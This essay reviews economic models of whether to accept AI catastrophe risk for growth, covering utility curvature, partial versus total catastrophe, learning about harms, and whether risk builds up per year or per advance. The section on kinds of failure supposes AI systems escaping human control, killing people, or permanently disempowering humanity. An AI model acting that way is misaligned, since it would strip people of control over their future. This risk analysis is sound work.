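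In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the LessWrong blogger harsimony (2024) tried several ways of limiting this effect. The post starts from a version in which AI brings a singularity and halves mortality, with a break-even risk of about 30%. Letting AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% instead increases the break-even risk to 52%. In that version, the acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth and can even exceed 100%, which is meaningless.

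The post then applies diminishing returns to population. The acceptable risk is 36% when welfare depends on the logarithm of population, and 8% when welfare has an upper limit as population grows. In the second case, welfare at today's population is so close to the limit that extra people add almost nothing, and nearly all the remaining gain comes from consumption.

The figure of 36% is doubtful because harsimony assumes that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing, and so sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, to simplify the algebra. Extinction has a fixed utility of zero, so adding a constant changes how far the present world's utility is above it, and the break-even risk depends on that difference. This is also why ū matters in Jones's own model.

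### New goods and a rising ceiling

An economist might accept that today's goods can provide only so much utility but doubt that this limit will stay fixed. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is the horse. Its economists would correctly find that utility levels off as people acquire more horses. Yet middle-class people today, with medicine and telephones, seem better off than anyone could be with only horses, however many they had.

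Economists usually value a new product by asking how much extra income would compensate people for losing it. If no quantity of horses makes up for the lack of medicine, no amount of income would be enough. A single measure of consumption then cannot describe both a society with medicine and one without it, even with better price statistics.

Trammell's alternative gives each kind of good its own diminishing returns. Suppose that L is the range of distinct goods and that people spread their total consumption C evenly over them. Utility is then

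u = L × [1 − (L/C)^(γ−1)] / (γ−1)

With L fixed, this is Jones's function with a ceiling of L/(γ−1). Inventing goods that are truly different from the old ones raises the ceiling in proportion. Bigger loaves of bread do not count, because people could already buy two small ones.

Growth in the range of distinct goods can greatly raise the break-even risk. Suppose γ = 2, the utility function is calibrated to today's value of a life-year, and the range grows by 1% a year with AI and 0.5% without it. Both rates are invented. At 10% consumption growth, the break-even risk is then 37%, against 4.9% when the range never changes. If AI made the range grow by 2% a year or more, the ceiling on utility would rise at least as fast as discounting reduces the weight on the future, so total welfare would be infinite, as it is after a singularity with log utility.

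Robert Aumann, a game theorist, made a similar point in 1977. He argued that the prizes in games like Bernoulli's need not be commodities. A prize might be an open-ended activity, such as entering a monastery, that leads to sensations a person has never had before.

Trammell presented his ideas as preliminary. In the abstract of a later paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he goes further and argues that standard models arbitrarily understate the benefits of growth, meaning by a potentially unlimited amount, because they omit new products. He seems right that the omission matters. But nobody has measured how quickly the range of distinct goods grows, let alone how AI would change it, so his argument undermines the low break-even risks without providing other estimates.

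### What people's choices reveal about γ

The break-even risks in the table depend heavily on whether γ is nearer 1 or 2. Economists have estimated γ from several kinds of behaviour, and the results conflict.

Investors accept much lower returns on bonds than on shares because bonds are safer, which suggests that γ is high. But people also save at modest interest rates even though they expect to be richer later, which suggests that γ is low. Economists call this mismatch the equity premium puzzle. One possible explanation, from Trammell's model, is that people know there will be new things to buy, so an extra dollar will still be useful to them when they are richer. Suppose interest rates are 5%, impatience accounts for 2 percentage points of that, and consumption grows by 2% a year. The standard formula then gives γ = 1.5. If the range of goods also grows by 1% a year, the same figures imply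 γ = 3. Habits or a desire to keep up with the neighbours could produce the same pattern, so the puzzle does not show that new goods are the cause.

Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, estimated γ from working hours. If extra money quickly lost its value, higher wages would lead people to work much less. Across 33 sets of published estimates, he found an average γ of about 1, and none fitted a value above 2. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, compared people's reported happiness with their incomes in more than fifty countries and estimated γ at about 1.26. With the common inputs, a γ of 1.26 gives a break-even risk of 17% for 10% growth and 31% for a singularity.

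The value of life itself allows a more direct test, since it is the quantity that the planner weighs against growth. In dollars, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, the top of this fraction rises by 1/v percent and the bottom falls by γ percent. The dollar value of a life-year therefore rises by

γ + 1/v percent

for each 1% rise in consumption. Economists call this ratio an elasticity. At today's v of 6, it is about 1.2 with log utility, 2.2 with γ = 2 and 3.2 with γ = 3. To put it another way, a person who consumes twice the average should value a year of life at about 2.2 times the average figure if utility is logarithmic, and at 4.3 times if γ is 2.

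*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) uses published studies to estimate that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 in other countries. Studies that follow one country over time give higher estimates. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2004) finds 1.5 to 1.7 for the United States, and *Survival Is a Luxury Good* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2000) finds 2 to 3 for Taiwan between 1982 and 1997.

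Turning each result into a value of γ, with v at 6, gives very different advice about AI.

| Elasticity of the value of life | Implied γ | Break-even risk, 10% growth | Break-even risk, singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (within the United States) | 0.43 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 (close to the figure for other countries) | 0.83 | 80% | 100% |
| 1.6 (United States, 1940–1980) | 1.43 | 12% | 19% |
| 2.5 (Taiwan, 1982–1997) | 2.33 | 3.4% | 4.8% |

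In the top row, 10% growth makes utility rise faster than discounting reduces its weight, so even without a singularity welfare is infinite.

The lower elasticities probably understate γ. They compare people by income, but the model concerns consumption, which varies less than income because richer people save more and some high incomes are temporary. If consumption rises by 0.7% for each 1% of income, an elasticity of 0.6 becomes about 0.86. Workers who earn more may also differ in other ways, such as how well they can avoid accidents. Comparisons over time avoid some of these problems, but medicine, workplace safety and attitudes to risk all changed as incomes rose. The official American figure is not evidence of the elasticity, because the Department of Transportation assumes an elasticity of 1 when it updates the figure each year.

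On balance, this evidence suggests that γ is between 0.5 and 3. That range is too wide to be useful, because it includes values at which almost any risk is acceptable and values at which hardly any risk is.

If the range of goods expands over time, the value of life should rise more slowly with income from one decade to the next than it does between rich and poor people in the same year. In the extreme case where the range grows as fast as consumption, the income elasticity of the value of life over time would be exactly 1, whatever γ is. Published studies instead find higher elasticities over time than between people in the same year. Their estimates are too rough to refute Trammell, but they don't support him.

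### Incomes that nobody has had

Even a perfect estimate of γ would describe utility only at incomes where people have made choices. Studies of danger pay cover workers, few of whom consume $400,000 a year, about ten times the American average. With 10% annual growth, the average person would pass that level after 23 years. At a total discount rate of 2%, 63% of the weight in the planner's sum falls after that date.

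The table below shows how much this matters if utility follows one rule up to ten times today's consumption and another beyond it. No study of ordinary workers could distinguish its first row from its second, or its third from its fourth.

| Utility up to ten times today's consumption | Utility beyond that | Break-even risk, 10% growth | Break-even risk, singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 36% | 100% |
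| Logarithmic | Flat | 12% | 17% |
| γ = 2 | γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| γ = 2 | Logarithmic | 8.3% | 100% |

For a singularity, the assumption about utility beyond the observed range of consumption can reverse the ranking. Even a perfect measurement of γ = 2 among living people would not establish whether the acceptable risk is 7% or 100%. The assumption matters less for 10% growth, where the two mixed cases, at 12% and 8.3%, are closer together than the pure ones. Estimates of γ are therefore more useful for judging fast growth than a singularity.

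Data on the very rich would extend the range of consumption we can study, since some people already consume thousands of times the average. But part of what they buy is status, which growth cannot give to everyone. They are also limited to goods that already exist, so a billionaire who gets no pleasure from spending another million might still benefit from new kinds of goods.

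## Extinction or partial loss

Utility at very high incomes matters only if AI development goes well. If it goes badly, how badly off people are depends on utility at low incomes. Jones assumes that failure kills everyone, but a disaster could instead halve people's incomes or kill a tenth of the population.

With a partial catastrophe like this, the economist must also choose the size of the loss, which is fixed for extinction. Survivors may rebuild, making the loss temporary, and they can learn from what went wrong and change how they use the technology. The planner still counts the welfare of everyone who lives after the disaster.

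### One gamble with different kinds of failure

Suppose AI either succeeds and multiplies everyone's consumption by 55, the gain in Jones's first model with log utility and a 1% hazard rate, or fails. Consumption then stays constant forever whether AI succeeds, AI fails, or the planner rejects AI, so the planner can compare yearly utilities and ignore discounting.

Call the yearly gain in utility from success G and the yearly loss from failure L. The gamble is worth taking as long as (1 − p) × G exceeds p × L, so the break-even risk is

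p* = G / (G + L)

With log utility, today's utility is 6 and a 55-fold rise in consumption takes it to 10, so the gain G is 4. Extinction loses all 6 units, so the break-even risk is 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. A catastrophe that halves consumption lowers utility by 0.69, so the break-even risk rises to 4/4.69, or 85%. One that destroys 90% of consumption lowers utility by 2.30, which gives a break-even risk of 4/6.30, or 63%.

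With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Success raises it from 6 to 6.98, so G is only 0.98. The break-even risk for extinction is 0.98/6.98, or 14%. Halving consumption lowers utility to 5, a loss of 1, so the break-even risk is 50%. Losing 90% of consumption lowers utility to −3, a loss of 9, so the break-even risk is 10%.

| What failure does | Utility afterwards, log | Break-even risk, log | Utility afterwards, γ = 2 | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
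|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves consumption | 5.31 | 85% | 5 | 50% |
| Cuts consumption by 90% | 3.70 | 63% | −3 | 10% |
| Kills half the population | 3 (average) | 57% | 3 (average) | 25% |
| Kills everyone | 0 | 40% | 0 | 14% |

The break-even risk more than doubles on either utility curve if the catastrophe halves consumption instead of causing extinction. With log utility (γ = 1), it rises by 45 percentage points. Changing γ from 2 to 1 raises the break-even risk for extinction by only 26 points.

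These figures assume that survivors never recover. If the halving instead lasts 35 years and consumption then returns to today's level, the loss is about half as large, because at the usual total discount rate of 2% the first 35 years carry about half the weight in the planner's sum. The break-even risk rises from 85% to 92% with log utility and from 50% to 66% with γ = 2. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, cite research by Nakamura and colleagues showing that countries regain about half the lost output on average after ordinary economic disasters. Nobody knows whether that would hold if the whole world collapsed at once, leaving no healthy economies to trade with.

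### Whether a 90% loss can be worse than death

With γ = 2, the planner should accept a 14% risk of extinction but only a 10% risk of a 90% cut in consumption. This implies that it would be better for everyone to die than for everyone to live on a tenth of what Americans consume today. The reason is that utility, 7 − 1/c, reaches zero when c is one seventh of today's consumption, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figure of $40,000. Below that level utility is negative, so every year of life counts as worse than being dead. The threshold is about $11,000 a year with γ = 3 and about $100 with log utility.

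Martin and Pindyck reach the same threshold from a different starting point. They ask what cut in a living person's consumption would be as bad as that person's death, given the price people put on small risks of death. With γ = 2 and a life worth seven times lifetime consumption, the answer is 88%. If a life is worth six times lifetime consumption, the answer is six sevenths, which leaves one seventh of consumption, as in Jones's formula. The threshold therefore appears whenever an economist combines constant curvature of 2 with an ordinary value of life, not only with Jones's utility function.

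Negative utility at low consumption is hard to believe as a description of people's lives. Jones notes that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries, which are not much above what most people have had for most of history. With γ = 2, utility at a fiftieth of today's American consumption is −43, so one year of such a life would cancel out seven years at the American level. The planner would have to conclude that most of human history was worse than nothing. Yet people who consume that little work hard to stay alive and raise children.

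Martin and Pindyck write that living on a quarter of normal consumption is, for most people, "far preferable to death". But their main estimates use γ = 3, which in their formula makes death equivalent to living on about 26% of normal consumption, and therefore slightly better than living on a quarter.

Jones also mentions a check that the economist Sherwin Rosen proposed. A year of life should be worth at least the consumption in it, because a person who dies loses that consumption. With γ = 2, a life-year is worth 7c − 1 times its consumption, so the formula fails this check when consumption is below 29% of today's American average. The formula therefore becomes unreliable at twice the consumption level at which it makes life worse than death.

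Losing 90% of one's income may be much worse than always having been poor. A collapse on that scale would probably bring hunger and violence, and some people might well prefer death to that. This is a reason to estimate the harm from hunger and violence directly, because the figure of −3 comes from the pay that comfortable American workers will accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, and they have no experience of hunger or violence.

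An economist could fix the formula by not letting utility fall below zero. A 90% loss would then be as bad as extinction, and the break-even risk would be 14%. Another option is to keep γ = 2 for consumption above today's level and use log utility below it, which gives a break-even risk of 30%. Viscusi and Masterman's estimates of the value of life outside the United States imply a γ near 1, which fits the second approach better. Even with the original formula, a 90% loss is less bad than extinction if survivors regain today's consumption within 55 years.

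### Deaths that leave survivors

Some disasters kill many people but barely affect the survivors' consumption. Martin and Pindyck's example is the flu pandemic of 1918–19, which killed about 4 to 5% of people in Europe and the United States. If γ is 2 and a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption, they find that the deaths of 5% of the population are as bad as a permanent 26% cut in everyone's consumption. Under these assumptions, a model that counted the pandemic as a 5% economic loss would miss most of the harm.

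In this kind of sum, the loss is proportional to the number of deaths. A disaster that kills 99% of people is 99% as bad as one that kills everyone, so the break-even risks for the two are almost identical.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. Survivors of the 99% war could eventually rebuild, with nearly all of human history still ahead of them, while extinction would end that history. He added that people who care about more than the sum of happiness have a similar reason to agree, because science, the arts and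 moral progress may have barely begun.

The discount rate largely determines whether an economic model can reflect Parfit's point. Suppose 99% of people die, the survivors consume as much as people do today, and the population grows back at 1% a year. Recovery takes about 460 years. At a total discount rate of 2%, this loss is 98% as large as the loss from extinction, because the planner gives almost no weight to anything that happens after the recovery. At 0.01%, this loss is 3.5% as large.

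In the gamble on a 55-fold gain with log utility, lowering the discount rate from 2% to 0.01% raises the break-even risk for a disaster that kills 99% of people from about 40% to 95%. The break-even risk for extinction stays at about 40%, because the gain from success also lasts forever, so a lower discount rate increases both the gain and the loss. If AI's benefits were temporary, for example because humanity would have become just as rich a century later without it, a low discount rate would make extinction risk much harder to accept.

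Parfit's argument depends on the survivors recovering. If a war that killed 99% of people left the rest unable to rebuild, or likely to die out later, it would be much closer to being as bad as extinction. The argument also depends on counting people who have not been born, so a planner who cares only about people alive today has no reason to accept it.

### How wealth and other threats change the price of safety

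*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points out that the share of consumption people would give up to avoid a proportional cut does not depend on how rich they are. With γ = 2, people should give up about 9% of their consumption to remove a 10% chance of its being permanently halved. The share they should give up to remove a 10% chance of extinction rises with consumption, from 38% at today's level to 57% at twice that level and 87% at ten times.

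Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect growth to make civilization safer in the long run, partly because rich societies will spend more on safety. This reasoning holds for extinction, but if AI's main danger is a proportional loss of income, growth alone gives people no reason to spend a larger share of their income on preventing it.

How much it is worth paying to prevent one disaster also depends on the other disasters people face. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with two disasters that are certain to strike at a future date, each of which would halve consumption. Consumption today is 1, γ is 2 and there is no discounting. Martin and Pindyck measure the value of preventing a disaster by the share of consumption people would give up, both today and at that date.

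1. If both disasters strike, consumption falls to a quarter. Welfare is −1 today and −4 later, or −5 in total.
2. If people prevent one of them at no cost, welfare is −1 − 2, or −3. Giving up 40% of consumption at both dates would bring this back to −5, so preventing one disaster is worth 40%.
3. If the other disaster didn't exist, preventing this one would be worth only 33%. The second threat makes people poorer later, so saving consumption at that date matters more to them.
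4. Preventing both is worth 60%, which is less than 40% plus 40%.

Now suppose preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since its 40% benefit exceeds its cost. But people should prevent only one, because paying for the first leaves them too poor for the second to be worth it. Welfare is −4.62 if they prevent one disaster and −4.73 if they prevent both.

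Martin and Pindyck also applied the method to seven real dangers, including a major pandemic, nuclear terrorism and a climate catastrophe. With γ = 2, preventing any one of them on its own is worth more than it costs, but the best policy is to prevent only five, leaving out the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. They stress that their inputs are rough, and the list changes with γ. With log utility, the dangers no longer interact, so each can be judged alone.

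If the disasters cause extinction, a second threat can instead reduce the value of removing the first. Suppose each of two threats has a 50% chance of killing everyone before the later date, and the other assumptions stay the same, with a life-year worth six years of consumption. Removing one threat is worth 60% of consumption if it is the only one, but 50% if the other remains, because people saved from the first threat may die from the second. An economist who studies AI risk without considering pandemics and nuclear war will therefore undervalue preventing a partial AI catastrophe and overvalue preventing extinction by AI, at least in simple cases like these.

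### Learning about harm by waiting or by using

In Jones's gamble, the planner decides once and everyone then either becomes rich or dies, so nobody can learn from the outcome. If a disaster leaves survivors, a model can also include how society discovers that a technology is dangerous and what it can still do about it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors that can each adopt a powerful new technology. Society is unsure how dangerous the technology is but learns more over time. After a disaster, some sectors may be unable to switch back to the old technology, so part of the damage is irreversible. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

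An example with invented numbers shows why waiting can be beneficial. A country can use AI for eleven years, and using it in every sector adds 10 units of output a year. There is a 20% chance that AI is harmful. If it is, one year of use in every sector causes 30 units of damage in each of the next ten years. By the end of the first year, the country knows whether AI is harmful, and it continues only if AI is safe.

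If the country adopts AI everywhere at once, it gains 10 units in the first year. It then has an 80% chance of gaining another 100 units and a 20% chance of losing 300, for an expected total of 10 + 80 − 60, or 30. If it waits a year, it gives up the first 10 units but avoids all the damage, for an expected total of 80. If it adopts AI in a tenth of the sectors, the expected total is 1 + 80 − 6, or 75.

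Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth should lead to slower adoption. The example suggests why. If AI improves so fast that the later gains and the later damage both double, adopting it at once yields 10 + 160 − 120 = 50, and waiting yields 160. The advantage of waiting rises from 50 to 110, because growth doubles the damage that waiting avoids but doesn't change the first-year gain that waiting gives up. If only the gains doubled, the advantage would stay at 50.

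Jones's first model implies the opposite. If AI raised growth from 10% to 20% a year, the highest hazard rate at which the planner should start using it would double, from 1.67% to 3.3%. In that model a catastrophe kills people, and the value of their lives today does not depend on how fast AI could make the economy grow. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology also does more damage. How faster progress should affect the pace of adoption therefore depends on whether the harm grows with the technology's power.

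Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes the assumption about learning by having regulators discover harms through real-world use. A summary in Economic Policy, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to judge in a laboratory. Gans finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

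The table applies his assumption to the same example.

| Policy in the first year | Harm shows with time, lasting damage | Harm shows only through use, lasting damage | Harm shows only through use, damage lasts one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use | 80 | Country learns nothing | Country learns nothing |
| Use in a tenth of sectors | 75 | 75 | 80.4 |
| Use in every sector | 30 | 30 | 84 |

The value of waiting depends on how information arrives. If it arrives with time, a country can learn by waiting, without adopting AI. If it comes only from use, a country that waits a year loses a year of benefits and is just as uncertain afterwards. Even then, rapid adoption everywhere isn't always best. A small trial is the best policy when the damage is lasting, and full adoption is best only when the damage is temporary. With temporary damage, full adoption would beat waiting by 84 to 80 even if time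 alone revealed the harm.

Gans's argument also requires that somebody survives to use the information. If the only harm is extinction, people can learn only from its not having happened yet, so they learn very little. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that the hazard rate is zero or 2% a year. After ten years without a catastrophe, the planner should still put the chance of the 2% rate at 45%. Learning by use helps with extinction risk only if smaller accidents warn of larger ones.

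Private companies may not follow either version of the best policy. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt the technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage they cause. In an earlier version of their paper, they also say that a single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough to fix this.

### Which kind of failure fits AI

Jones writes that if AI's goals differ from ours, humans could be "left behind or even annihilated". His model includes only annihilation. Other failures need other forms:

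- A terrorist who used AI to engineer a pandemic might kill a large share of the population and leave survivors who consume about as much as before. Martin and Pindyck's model of deaths fits this best, along with Parfit's question about what happens afterwards.
- AI systems that escaped human control might kill everyone, but they might also do damage that people eventually stop and repair.
- Misinformation and lost jobs cause partial harm, and people can undo some of it. Gans's argument for learning through use is strongest here.
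- People might permanently lose control over their future to AI systems, or to a few people who command them, and still live comfortably.

The last possibility, which writers on AI safety call disempowerment, fits these models worst. Suppose humans lose all control but keep today's consumption. Utility stays at 6, L is zero, and the break-even risk is 100%, so the planner should accept any risk of disempowerment for a chance of growth. If the AI systems also made people 55 times richer, the planner would count the outcome as a success. Many people would disagree, but the utility function has no term for people's control over what happens.

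An economist could put a value on control by asking how much consumption people would give up to keep it, much as Martin and Pindyck translate deaths into lost consumption. If the answer were half, disempowerment at today's consumption would count as a halving of consumption, and the break-even risk would be 85% for log utility and 50% for γ = 2. No market puts a price on control in the way that wages for dangerous jobs put a price on risk, so the economist would have to rely on surveys.

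A model can allow for both kinds of failure. If a failure has a 20% chance of causing extinction and otherwise halves consumption, the break-even risk based on the average loss is 70% with log utility and 33% with γ = 2. If the chance of extinction is 50%, the figures are 54% and 22%. The planner therefore needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is and how likely people are to survive one.

Existing forecasts don't reliably distinguish extinction from partial loss. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a researcher who expected everyone to die and one who expected people to live on without power could give the same answer. Forecasters could instead give separate probabilities for extinction, mass deaths with survivors, and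 a lasting loss of control, and estimate how long recovery would take. Their answers would still be guesses, since no past disaster has affected the whole world in this way. Better evidence is possible on how people learn about harms, because developers can record which harms they found in tests before release and which appeared only in use.

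## Risk from each advance or from each year

AI could cause a disaster because people keep running a dangerous system for another year, or because someone switches on a more powerful one. In Jones's first model the two risks rise together, since every year of use brings more growth and more risk. The difference matters when a government considers slowing AI down, because a slower pace means more years at each level of technology but the same number of advances.

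State risk is the danger that builds up with each year, and transition risk is the danger that comes with each advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called transition risk "step risk". *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference guide, gives asteroids as an example of state risk, because if nobody can deflect them, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A scientific experiment that might go catastrophically wrong is a transition risk, because running it in 2030 is as dangerous as running it in 2029.

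### How slowing down changes the risk

Suppose a stretch of progress takes ten years at normal speed and carries a hazard rate of 1% a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.1, so the probability of catastrophe is 9.5%. At half speed the same progress takes twenty years, and the effect on risk depends on what drives the hazard rate:

- If risk accrues per year, the hazard rate stays at 1%. Cumulative hazard doubles to 0.2, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 18%.
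- If risk accrues per advance, half as many advances a year means half the hazard rate. Cumulative hazard is still 0.1 and the probability is still 9.5%.
- If the hazard rate rises with the square of speed, it falls to a quarter. Cumulative hazard is 0.05 and the probability is 4.9%. This could happen if developers in a hurry skip tests, or if new systems interact in ways that nobody has time to notice.

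| Speed | Risk accrues per year | Risk accrues per advance | Hazard rate rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Normal | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Half | 18% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| A tenth | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Stopped forever | 100% in the end | 0% | 0% |

Permanent stagnation is the safest choice if all risk comes from advances, but if the risk comes with each passing year, a stagnant world eventually ends in catastrophe. At a 1% annual risk, such a world has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a millennium.

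Stopping and slowing down are also different policies. Under pure transition risk, a society that spreads the same advances over a thousand years still faces a 9.5% risk, and it can reduce that risk only by giving up some of the advances.

Whether the risk comes from each advance or from each year also changes what Jones's planner should do. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a 1% hazard rate, the planner runs the AI until consumption has risen by 57%. The table shows the best policy if a regulator halves that growth rate to 5%.

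| What drives the hazard rate | Hazard rate at half speed | Best length of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1% | None | 1 | 0% |
| Advances | 0.5% | 9 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| Square of speed | 0.25% | 22 years | 3 | 5% |

If risk accrues per year, slower growth makes the AI not worth the risk, and the planner never starts. If risk rises with the square of speed, slowing down reduces the risk taken for each gain in consumption, so the planner accepts slightly more total risk and ends up almost twice as rich as at full speed. All three rows use the same value of life and the same hazard rate at full speed.

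### A hazard function with an exponent for speed

In the version of their paper dated December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put these possibilities into one equation for the hazard rate δ:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which in the model also sets the most people could consume, and Ȧ is how much technology the world adds each year. The variable x is the share of potential consumption that people don't give up for safety. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous advanced technology is, ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to Ȧ, and β measures how much giving up consumption improves safety.

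If people give up nothing for safety, x is 1 and the effect of speed follows in three steps.

1. The world spends 1/Ȧ years on each unit of technology.
2. Multiplying the hazard rate by this time gives the risk from each unit, δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^(ζ−1).
3. Adding this up over every level of technology the world will pass through gives cumulative risk.

Speed affects cumulative risk only through the exponent ζ − 1. If ζ is below 1, acceleration lowers the risk, because the world spends less time at each level of technology. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is above 1, acceleration raises the risk. The three columns of the first table show ζ = 0, 1 and 2. Jones's models correspond to ζ = 1 and α = −1, so each proportional gain in technology carries the same risk however fast it comes.

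With pure state risk (ζ = 0), Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a temporary acceleration can lower total risk even while it raises the hazard rate. If new technology is riskier than old, the hazard rate rises during the acceleration, but the world spends less time at the levels of technology it passes through. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization of the past century again.

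Acceleration helps only if cumulative risk is finite, which requires technology to eventually drive the hazard rate towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this possibility to argue against placing enormous value on reducing extinction risk. With x fixed at 1, the equation gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall.

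### Why risk might rise and then fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach their result because richer people buy more safety. The planner in their model can lower the hazard rate by giving up consumption, for example by banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic detection.

As long as β is larger than α, growth lets people lower the hazard rate without consuming less. In the simulation, α is 1, β is 2 and ζ is 0. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consuming the same amount as before and spend the whole gain on safety, x, the fraction of potential consumption they choose, halves. The hazard rate is then multiplied by 2 × ¼, which cuts it in half.

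Each year the planner weighs the utility lost by giving up a little consumption against the resulting reduction in hazard times the value of civilization's future. When people are poor, extra consumption adds so much utility that the planner gives up none, so risk rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the share given up grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

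Whether the fall is fast enough depends on γ, the curvature of utility. The benefit of 1% more consumption is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. The planner keeps this benefit proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future.

- If γ is above 1, the benefit of extra consumption shrinks towards zero while the value of the future levels off. The hazard rate therefore has to shrink towards zero too, and it does so exponentially. Cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely.
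- If γ is 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/time, which is too slow. With the other inputs from their simulation, the chance of survival eventually halves every time the age of the economy doubles.
- If γ is below 1, the benefit of consumption grows as fast as the value of the future, so the hazard rate settles at a constant. With γ = 0.5 and the same inputs, it settles at 0.5% a year.

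The caution that a higher γ gives Jones's planner is what makes long-run survival possible here.

The simulation uses γ = 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a discount rate of 2%. It begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, a figure from Stern's climate review. The hazard rate rises until about 2049 and then declines. From today onward, the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. If technology advanced ten years overnight, the world would skip a decade of risk, which would lower cumulative hazard by 0.011 and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

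This is a small gain for a ten-year leap, and it depends on setting ζ to zero. If the same risk came from each advance instead of each year, and people's safety measures did not change, the leap would gain nothing.

Permanent stagnation eventually does much more harm in the simulation. A stagnant world would be safer for some time, because its hazard rate would stay at 0.1% instead of rising to nearly 0.2%. But within 430 years, it would have accumulated more risk than the growing world ever will. Very slow growth can also make long-run survival impossible. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, the power would have to be greater than five with these inputs.

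### When safety policy responds to speed

Policy can also change the effect of transition risk. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, this threshold is 5, compared with 1 without policy.

For example, suppose ζ is 2 and technology briefly advances at twice its usual speed. If the planner didn't react, the hazard rate would quadruple. Instead, the planner cuts consumption to 57% of what it would otherwise be, which brings the hazard rate down to 1.3 times its usual level. The same progress takes half as long, so its cumulative risk falls by a third.

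This is a weak basis for optimism about fast AI development. The result depends on people accepting a 43% cut in consumption while the acceleration lasts, and few advocates of acceleration propose that.

The result also assumes that one safety measure can cover many dangerous experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this is true of some measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of others, such as safety equipment that every laboratory needs its own set of. They admit that their equation exaggerates the effect, and claim only that policy can change the conditions under which acceleration lowers transition risk.

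### The rewritten paper

In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked whether speeding up all technology lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, and they concluded that it typically does. In the abstract that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab posted in December 2025, they instead ask which growth rate minimizes risk. They write that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that below it growth involves no tradeoff between consumption and cumulative risk. They also object that earlier studies treat stagnation as perfectly safe, which it is not if any dangerous technology already exists.

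2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter commentary, quotes the passage on how the two kinds of risk combine. If the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

The safest speed is easy to work out when the only risks are state risk and a transition risk whose yearly rate rises with the square of speed. Suppose that at normal speed, state risk contributes 0.01 and transition risk 0.09 to a cumulative hazard of 0.1. At a third of normal speed, state risk triples to 0.03 and transition risk falls to 0.03. The total is 0.06, the lowest possible. At a tenth of normal speed, the total is 0.109, which is higher than at normal speed.

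If the two contributions are reversed, with 0.09 from state risk and 0.01 from transition risk, the safest speed is three times the normal one. Both worlds have a 9.5% chance of catastrophe at normal speed, but the planner in the first should slow down and the planner in the second should speed up.

2PM concluded from the new version that slowing progress "usually increases the total probability of civilizational failure". That holds only if the world is already moving more slowly than the safest speed, and the existence of some state risk does not establish that it is. The new framing is more useful than the old one because it shows the need to measure the size of each kind of risk at the present speed.

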